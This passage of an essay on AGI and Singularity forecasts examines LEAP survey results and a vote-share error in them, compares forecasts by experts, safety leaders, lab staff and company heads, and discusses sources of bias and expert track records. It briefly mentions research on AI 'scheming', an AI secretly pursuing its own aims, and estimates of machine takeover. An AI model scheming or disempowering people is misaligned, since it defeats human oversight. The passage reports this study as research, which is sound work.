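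Individual experts disagreed a great deal. For example, a quarter of them predicted that drugs AI had helped discover would bring in more than half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted less than a tenth.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in forecasts came from such disagreement and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. They used the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI centres on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The overall mean is 2045, and the variance between the experts is

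((2035 − 2045)² + (2055 − 2045)²) / 2 = 100.

Each expert's own variance is 10² = 100, so the average variance within experts is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. LEAP's real forecasts divide almost the same way, with 51 per cent of the variation between experts and 49 per cent within them. These figures are averages over many questions from 2025, and the split for AGI dates could be different.

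Even if these two experts both centred their forecasts on 2045, much uncertainty would remain, because the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall only from about 14 years (the square root of 200) to 10. However, a minister who consults only one of them will hear a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 years and may never learn that an equally qualified person would have given a date two decades away.

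The example also shows how experts can disagree widely without their professions explaining any of the disagreement. If the expert who says 2035 is typical of computer scientists and the one who says 2055 is typical of economists, knowing a person's profession helps a lot in predicting their forecast. But it doesn't help if each profession has as many people who say 2035 as say 2055, because both professions then average 2045. LEAP's results are much closer to the second case.

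### The 23 per cent chance that was really a vote

In LEAP's first report, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The report cited the figure as evidence that most experts expected less progress than the heads of AI companies did.

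But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of its three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match for what had happened. The answers were predicted shares of a vote, not the chance of rapid progress. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win, and nobody can work out the second number from the first.

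Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, then worked out how much it could matter. To adapt titotal's figures, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely. If it happens, she expects 90 per cent of the panel to vote "rapid", and if it doesn't, she still expects 20 per cent to do so. The share she should expect, on average, is

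0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 per cent,

which is well above the probability she started with. Even 36 is the best answer only because the institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible results. Under a rule that scored the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20, because that is the more likely result.

Hardly anyone would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. The published 23 per cent is probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities, and nobody can now work out the proportions.

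The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it can't fix the problems with the answers. Copies of the original are still in circulation, so people will probably keep citing the "23 per cent chance".

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas the institute can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. He also pointed out that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. Both replies are reasonable, but a forecaster who expects rapid progress and trusts the panel can give the same number as one who thinks the panel will vote at random, so readers can't tell which view a forecaster holds. titotal suggests asking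 people directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a question about votes that the institute can score. Answering the extra question would have taken the panellists perhaps another minute.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which was far too ambitious for a minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some people believed the slow scenario had already come true. Two panellists could therefore have expected the same machines in 2030 but chosen different scenarios.

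### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, covered AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the published summary describes a harder test, in which the system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. Readers who see only the footnote will think the panel was forecasting when a more capable system would arrive.

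According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance and put the date at 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI comes this century, and their median estimate of the chance of that is 80 per cent. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. The chance would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

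The question also has a milder form of the problem with the 23 per cent. It did ask for a probability, but it was the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, and expects her colleagues to argue about it for another five years, should answer 2045. A delay of that length seems plausible given the dispute over Altman's announcement of the singularity. Karger's defence is also weaker here, because in 2025 the institute planned to run LEAP for three years, and somebody would have to reassemble the panel to score a forecast about 2050.

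The institute had not asked the AGI question before, so it can't show whether these dates have moved. It did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will have become by 2040. Panellists divide their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

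These are small changes for nine months of fast progress. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, who moved by more than one level, 15 per cent of all participants went up and 11 per cent went down. After the same nine months, those who went down expected AI to matter much less than they had before.

Level 10 is the closest LEAP comes to asking about the Singularity, which Vinge also compared to the rise of human life on Earth. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching Level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. AI could reach that level without an intelligence explosion, for example if ordinary companies slowly built billions of capable machines, so their probability of a Singularity by 2040 should be even lower.

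In 2025, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did, but by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress on at least two questions. They gave an earlier date for AGI, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

### Safety leaders, Anthropic's staff and company heads

Outside LEAP, people's affiliations seem to matter much more. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees about AGI and the risk of catastrophe, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the latest date any of them gave was 2045, still earlier than LEAP's median of 2050.

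In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the numbers of respondents as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It adds that the two groups held similar views about what AI could already do but disagreed about how quickly it would improve.

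On average, the staff said AI would be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while employed US adults said 28 per cent. This comparison is less fair than the one about discoveries, because the two groups have different jobs. A programmer at Anthropic and a roofer in Ohio could have the same beliefs about AI but give very different answers about their own work. The staff also have more experience of large time savings from AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff and 26 per cent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

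Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues wanted to know whether people disagree more about AI's abilities or about what those abilities will do to the economy, and this result suggests they disagree more about the abilities. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1 per cent for the staff and 5.4 per cent for the public. Even the public's answers imply growth well above the 2 or 3 per cent that Americans are used to, and few members of the public can have meant to predict that.

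The heads of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates than anyone else. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman said in late 2025 he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models" able to do things people cannot. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than people at almost everything by 2027. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought AI might exceed the intelligence of all humans by 2027 or 2028.

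Murphy and colleagues summarise the company heads' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but not every forecast fits that range. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said AGI might take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035, which is close to the safety leaders' forecasts. Company heads have obvious reasons to sound optimistic, but that alone doesn't make them wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had recently overestimated the pace of progress only slightly, while most other groups had underestimated it.

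### What the dates refer to

The table shows what each group was forecasting.

| Group or person | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
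| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Median 2033 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2025 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 |

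A Nobel-level discovery is much narrower than AGI. A system could make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a small office, so an Anthropic employee who answers "by 2030" may agree entirely with a LEAP expert who expects AGI in 2050. The 91 per cent is also a share of people, not the probability that the staff assign to a discovery by 2030.

The safety leaders' definition of AGI was stricter than LEAP's in some ways and looser in others. Their AGI had to do physical jobs as well, which should have made their dates later. One of them said the date would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs. But their AGI could fail at nearly a tenth of all roles, whereas LEAP's had to succeed in every non-physical occupation. The safety leaders were also asked when the technology would make automation feasible, while LEAP's panellists had to allow time for a company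 to sell the system and for their colleagues to accept that it was AGI. LEAP's 2050 date also assumes that AGI will come this century, which makes the date earlier than it would otherwise be.

We can't add these differences up exactly, but they seem too small to explain the whole gap. About 73 per cent of the safety leaders gave AGI at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The typical LEAP expert gives it only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, if we again multiply the two medians (0.8 × 25 per cent). The two groups must really disagree to some extent, though much of that disagreement probably arises because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety.

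The groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even harder to compare. The median safety leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth round, in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by the same date at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid.

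LEAP defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That definition covers an AI-designed virus that killed a billion people, even if the rest recovered, but not a permanent machine takeover that killed nobody. The safety leaders' question covers only the takeover. This difference could matter a good deal, since one safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another pointed out that "permanent human disempowerment" is hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have over our time even now.

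The safety leaders also disagreed widely about the danger. Their estimates ran from 5 to 95 per cent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 per cent. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so their dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in their estimates of the danger.

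## Checking experts for bias

AI safety leaders expect AGI around 2033 and LEAP's experts around 2050, and different definitions of AGI don't seem to explain the whole gap. One group may have better evidence, or something besides evidence may be influencing one or both groups. Sceptics tend to suspect believers of greed or religious longing, and believers tend to suspect sceptics of complacency or wounded pride. These suspicions are hard to use unless we know how the bias would work, which way it would shift forecasts, whether there is any sign of it, and how much to allow for it.

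### Who takes up the subject

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers give the Singularity a 50 per cent chance and the other 800 give it 5 per cent, so the average is 14 per cent. People like to work on things they think will matter. A fifth of the believers therefore take up the subject (40 people), but only 2 per cent of the doubters do (16 people). The average among these 56 specialists is

(40 × 50 + 16 × 5) / 56 ≈ 37 per cent.

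A journalist who interviews only specialists will hear a figure more than twice the profession's average, even though nobody in this example has lied, learned anything or changed their mind. The 944 researchers who chose other subjects average just under 13 per cent, so nearly all the distortion is among the specialists.

If we knew how likely each kind of researcher was to enter the field, we could correct the distortion. Each believer among the specialists stands for 5 researchers and each doubter for 50, so weighting them accordingly brings the average back to 14 per cent. But nobody knows the real rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. If believers were only twice as likely as doubters to enter, the specialists would average 20 per cent. The 14 per cent figure may also be wrong, because it is what researchers thought before any of them had studied the question, and further study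 might show that the believers were right.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to dates, using a collection of public predictions from MIRI. People who worked on AGI gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who seemed to give earlier dates than people outside AI. Of the 41 predictions made in 2000 or later, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, so an average of published predictions mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

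AI Impacts treats the two-decade gap as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection. The effect could be larger, though, if working on AGI also teaches people about obstacles and pushes their dates later, which would narrow the gap. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers two other explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do, or their work may show them what everyone else will learn later. Todd found that most groups have recently underestimated AI progress, so some of the gap was probably foresight.

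Selection affects sceptics too. A researcher who thinks the Singularity is nonsense will rarely write about it at length, so the few who do tend to have unusually strong views. Forecasters who become worried about AI may leave to work on AI safety, which would lower the average level of worry among those who stay. And some of the firmest sceptics won't take part in surveys. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) that Hubert Dreyfus called their questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They then sent personal emails to press 28 people who hadn't answered, and three responded. None of the three expected human-level AI later than the average respondent did. This is slightly reassuring, but people who respond to a personal email are not very representative of sceptics who reject the survey outright, as Dreyfus did.

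Studying the subject may also change people's minds. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that people who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risks could have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried could have thought about them more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the same people's views before and after an event at Harvard. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them.

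So arguments can persuade newcomers, at least for an evening. But the audience had chosen to come, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. Audience members also became more confident in their estimates, even those whose estimates hadn't changed, which is a reason to give little weight to how sure an expert sounds.

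People with settled views are much harder to persuade. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months, and incentives, to share their best arguments. Neither side changed the other's views much. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist 3 per cent. It is therefore very unlikely that the superforecasters were sceptical just because they hadn't heard the arguments.

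It helps to ask specialists what they believed before they took up the subject. Someone who first put the probability of a singularity at 5 per cent and raised it to 40 after two years of work can tell us what changed their mind. A specialist whose estimate was 50 per cent from the start and never moved may be right, but gives us less reason to think that studying the subject made a difference.

### Money and employment

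An engineer who owns shares in a frontier lab gets richer if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Even if she is honest, she may read hopeful evidence more generously than discouraging evidence. Colleagues who lose faith may also leave, which would make the remaining staff more optimistic on average.

Companies' influence on what their staff publish is easier to document than their influence on what their staff believe. In Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee calls the company's review of papers and blog posts an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than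 claims about its downsides. Unnamed former employees are not ideal witnesses, but if they are right, we can infer very little from a lab's silence about a danger. When a lab does publish evidence of a danger, we should take it more seriously, because it got past reviewers who had reasons to stop it.

A lab also has conflicting interests. Talk of imminent superintelligence attracts investors and recruits, but also regulators. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 divided people who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". The opportunists, in his view, are chief executives who want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. An editorial in *Nature*, part of which the AI Now Institute reproduces, argues that doomsday talk helps technology companies because it encourages investment and *weakens*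 the case for regulating them.

Andreessen and *Nature* agree that the warnings serve the companies, but for opposite reasons. We can't judge whether a warning is true by calling it self-serving if that label applies whether the warning leads to more regulation or less. Andreessen's interest is easier to identify, since he invests in AI and regulation could cost him money.

AI safety research outside the companies depends on a small number of donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. METR, which estimated how far AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, has hired people from frontier labs and from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Coefficient. Donors usually support people who share their worries, so their money can increase the share of worried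 people in a field without changing anybody's mind. But safety researchers also have reason to go easy on the labs, because many of them have close friends and former colleagues there.

University researchers have mixed interests too. Companies own the best models, and an academic who needs a company's money or access to its models has a reason not to offend it. But academics can also benefit from concern about AI. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe say other academics took up the study of models' inner workings partly because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

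Critics have financial incentives too. Researchers who study present harms compete with safety groups for grants and press attention, which gives them a reason to call superintelligence a distraction. Writers on either side also have a reason to sound certain, because a book that gives machines a 14 per cent chance of replacing us would be harder to sell than one that predicts it or calls the whole idea a hoax.

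| Group | Reasons to call the Singularity near or dangerous | Reasons to call it distant or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-lab staff with shares | Investment, recruits, and rules that keep out competitors | Less regulation and less public anger |
| University researchers | Grants and students for a fashionable subject | Good relations with companies, and money for rival subjects |
| AI safety groups | Donations from people who fear AI | Good relations with the labs |
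| AI ethics groups | Attention for warnings about the companies' power | Money and attention for present harms |
| Authors and commentators | Readers who enjoy alarm | Readers who enjoy a debunking |

These interests may not affect people's beliefs very much. Field asked his respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. We would expect a difference in that direction if money biased people's answers, but it is small, and few respondents worked in industry. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, a much bigger difference, but that could be because people who already worry about these risks choose to work on safety. The best check would be to compare people who know the same things but have different employers, such as an engineer who still holds her shares in a lab and a former colleague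 who has sold his.

### Hope, fear and the charge of religion

People's beliefs about AI are related to what they want from it. Field also asked when we should build AGI. Respondents who wanted it built soon rated the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. Whether an off switch will work doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so wishes may have influenced some of these answers. But beliefs can also influence wishes, since people who trust the off switch have less reason to wait.

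Hope should push people's forecasts earlier, especially if they want the Singularity to arrive in time to save them from death. Fear could push them either way. A frightened person may see a threat in every new model, or may decide that the danger is far off because a near one is too unpleasant to think about.

Critics often call the Singularity a religious idea, and they can cite Kurzweil's own words. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the Singularity our "destiny" and that, when asked in a documentary whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Grba repeats the old joke that the Singularity is "the rapture of the geeks" in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), and attributes its appeal partly to infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality.

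Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, an essay from 2020, makes the same charge against people who fear superintelligence. It compares their reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal reward outweighs anything we give up on earth. The essay claims that they think even an infinitesimal chance of extinction makes AI the most important issue of our time, so they no longer need evidence. But few of the worried experts rely on infinitesimal chances. The median safety leader put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 per cent. That figure may be much too high, but anyone who believes it has reason to worry without Pascal's argument.

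The comparison with religion is useful when it leads us to look for particular faults, such as prophecies that people still believe however often they fail, or a community that punishes doubt. But we can't use it to determine whether a machine can design a better machine. A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be right. Many religions have predicted that the world will end in fire, and astronomers expect the Sun to cause something similar.

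Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more specific accusation. They invented the word TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman minds or life in space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

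According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people who want AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability for the harm their systems do. They also argue that it is hard to build a safe system when nobody has defined its uses (summarised in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*), and engineers can assess that argument without knowing anything about eugenics.

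Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this critique. Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop, yet both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan denies that people who hold one of the seven beliefs hold them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. As for religion, atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years worry about it more than people who don't.

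Brennan is right that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, but the concession about shared assumptions matters more to anyone judging the experts. If a television producer invites Andreessen and Yudkowsky, they will argue fiercely about whether superintelligence will save us or kill us. Viewers may not notice that neither guest doubts that AI will transform the world, even though that is the claim viewers most need to hear debated.

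Sceptics have ideologies as well. Current Affairs introduces its essay by saying that "the world's worst people" are trying to bring about the Singularity. People who feel that way have a reason to hope the idea is false, and to read its supporters carelessly. Grba complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't explain how superintelligence would arise, but Current Affairs, which is no friendlier to Bostrom, describes a chapter of the book that sets out several routes, including copying the brain and selecting embryos. A simple precaution is to write down the claim without its author's name, then ask whether we would accept it from someone we liked.

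### Professional pride

Pride in their field might lead AI researchers to call it powerful but safe. The AI Impacts survey shows some sign of this, since most respondents blamed public concern largely on misunderstandings of AI research. But other answers were much less defensive. The survey described Stuart Russell's worry that a very capable system might follow its instructions to the letter and still do something nobody wanted, and 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

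Pride in a method is harder to spot. Some of the researchers who told AAAI that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI presumably worked on other approaches. A researcher who has spent twenty years on symbolic reasoning would naturally like it to be the missing ingredient, just as a company that has spent billions on scaling would like scaling to be enough. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more inclined than academics to agree that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40), although they have no obvious reason to take pride in those methods. When an expert says that AI lacks something essential, it is worth checking whether the expert works on that very thing.

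Forecasters also have a method to defend. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. This works well on most questions, but it may make them slow to accept an event with no precedent.

Safety researchers can become attached to the dangers they study. Transformer describes a 2025 paper on "scheming", which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The team behind the paper compared scheming research to attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, and warned that worried researchers may read too much into a model's apparently rogue behaviour. The team didn't dismiss the danger, but asked for more rigorous experiments. That is the right remedy, because researchers who run well-designed experiments can get results they didn't want.

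### Beliefs that spread through a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how ideas about AI safety spread. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. In their account, four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

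They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job at a technology company to reduce the dangers of AI, and uses research that others post on those forums. By then, the student's fears, career and evidence have all come from the same community.

All four activities can strengthen a belief without adding evidence for it. A forecast on a forum may influence the next forecaster, whose similar number then looks like confirmation. A researcher may choose a problem because the forums consider it urgent, and the resulting paper makes the problem look more established. The sponsor of a prize chooses the question and often the winning answers. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, greatly increased the money available for these activities. The fund closed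 when his company went bankrupt, but the community continued.

These beliefs can also influence the law. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to explain why policymakers use the word "safety" differently. For the White House in 2022, it included protecting people from discrimination by automated systems. A 2024 Californian bill was mainly about preventing mass casualties and enormous financial losses. An expert who testifies that a model is "safe" may be using only one of these definitions, and legislators may not realise there is another.

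Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so their study can't show that AI safety researchers are unusually inward-looking. Roytburg and Miller found that AI ethics researchers kept to their own group almost as often. Mainstream academics also had shared beliefs. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed the safety community as "very fringe".

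Insiders defend their way of working mainly by arguing that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The forums, by contrast, can provide detailed criticism within days.

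The need for speed is a good reason to post work on a forum first, but not to publish it only there. Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That reason has nothing to do with speed, and it reflects a dangerous attitude for anyone who wants to find out whether they are wrong.

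Krueger published this criticism on LessWrong, the forum where many of the community's members post, and Transformer published its own criticism even though Coefficient is its main funder. So the community is at least not suppressing doubt. Still, if several of its members give the same date for AGI, it is worth asking each of them where the date came from.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

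Every expert in this dispute has a possible motive for bias, so disqualifying people for having one would leave nobody. We would also still not know whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it. Tobacco companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes lung cancer, but proving them wrong took studies of patients.

AI Impacts sensibly limits its argument about selection bias to predictions that depend on personal judgement, and excludes those that come from an explicit procedure other people can check. If an economist who owns shares in the frontier lab where she works publishes a model of research productivity, her shares mostly don't matter, because we can examine her data and equations. But they matter a good deal if she predicts a singularity in 2029 based on a strong feeling.

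An accusation of bias is also almost impossible to answer. When critics objected to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, Katja Grace told Scientific American that such criticism was "probably hard to head off", though she supposed she could denounce the movement. Doing so would not have shown whether her survey was sound.

Motives are more useful for deciding how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose you give a 20 per cent chance that AI will greatly speed up its own development within five years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will. You think he would be 90 per cent likely to say so if it were true and 80 per cent likely if it were false. His announcement should raise your odds only slightly, from 1:4 to 1.125:4 (because 90/80 = 1.125), which is a probability of about 22 per cent.

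Suppose the same announcement comes from a well-known sceptic whose books say the opposite. You think she would be 30 per cent likely to make it if it were true and only 3 per cent likely if it were false. Your odds should rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71 per cent. In practice you should move less, because you can only guess how likely she was to change her mind for a bad reason.

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known statement against interest in this dispute when he left Google in May 2023 and warned about AI. He had worked there since 2013, and his warnings cast doubt on the value of his own life's work, so it is hard to believe that he was promoting a product or defending his field. But he was 75 and already famous, so he gave up much less by leaving than a young engineer with a mortgage would. His departure is also stronger evidence that he believed his warnings than that they were correct.

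Other cases are harder to classify. When Altman called for limits on AI that improves itself, he seemed to be acting against his own interest, since the limits would restrict his company. But they would also restrict his competitors, and Andreessen would say that Altman intended this. Torres gave up a place among longtermist philosophers to become one of their fiercest critics, which counts in favour of Torres's sincerity just as leaving Google counts in favour of Hinton's. If turning against one's own side were enough reason to believe someone, we would have to believe both Torres and Hinton.

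Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2020 Current Affairs cited both Bengio and LeCun as experts who had little concern about superintelligence. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about it, while LeCun, according to Field, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. All three had the same professional reason to defend neural networks, so pride can't explain why they disagree. Working for a big technology company doesn't easily explain it either, since LeCun spent years at Meta and Hinton spent ten at Google.

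## Checking experts' past predictions

Hinton's and LeCun's forecasting records, unlike their motives, might show which of them is right about AI, but only if people can learn to predict AI well.

### When expertise produces good predictions

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that skilled judgement develops only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what an expert observes now is a reliable sign of what happens later, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about expert judgement but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who noticed signs that a house was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often confident people are wrong.

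An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't describe the signs. A nurse who sees many sick babies soon finds out when she was wrong. Kahneman, by contrast, interviewed candidates for officer training as a young army psychologist in Israel and felt he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

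In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed researchers' conflicting findings about experts' skill to the kinds of tasks the experts performed. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters become highly skilled with experience, but stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts often don't. Nurses, doctors and auditors do some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

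Long-range political forecasting is one of the tasks experts do worst. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the difficulty of the task rather than the specialists. They doubt that anyone could have foreseen the history of the twentieth century, since it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

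Only the short-range parts of the Singularity question give forecasters much chance to learn from their mistakes. Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, tend to follow a trend, and forecasters can check a prediction for next year within months. The same is largely true of data centres' electricity use. It is harder to predict how much AI will speed up AI research, because the figures are new and companies hold most of them. A forecast of the date of human-level AI can be checked only once, and a forecaster who says 2050 may die before then. Nobody has had any practice predicting intelligence explosions. So a person could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores but no better than a newspaper reader at predicting what will follow human-level AI.

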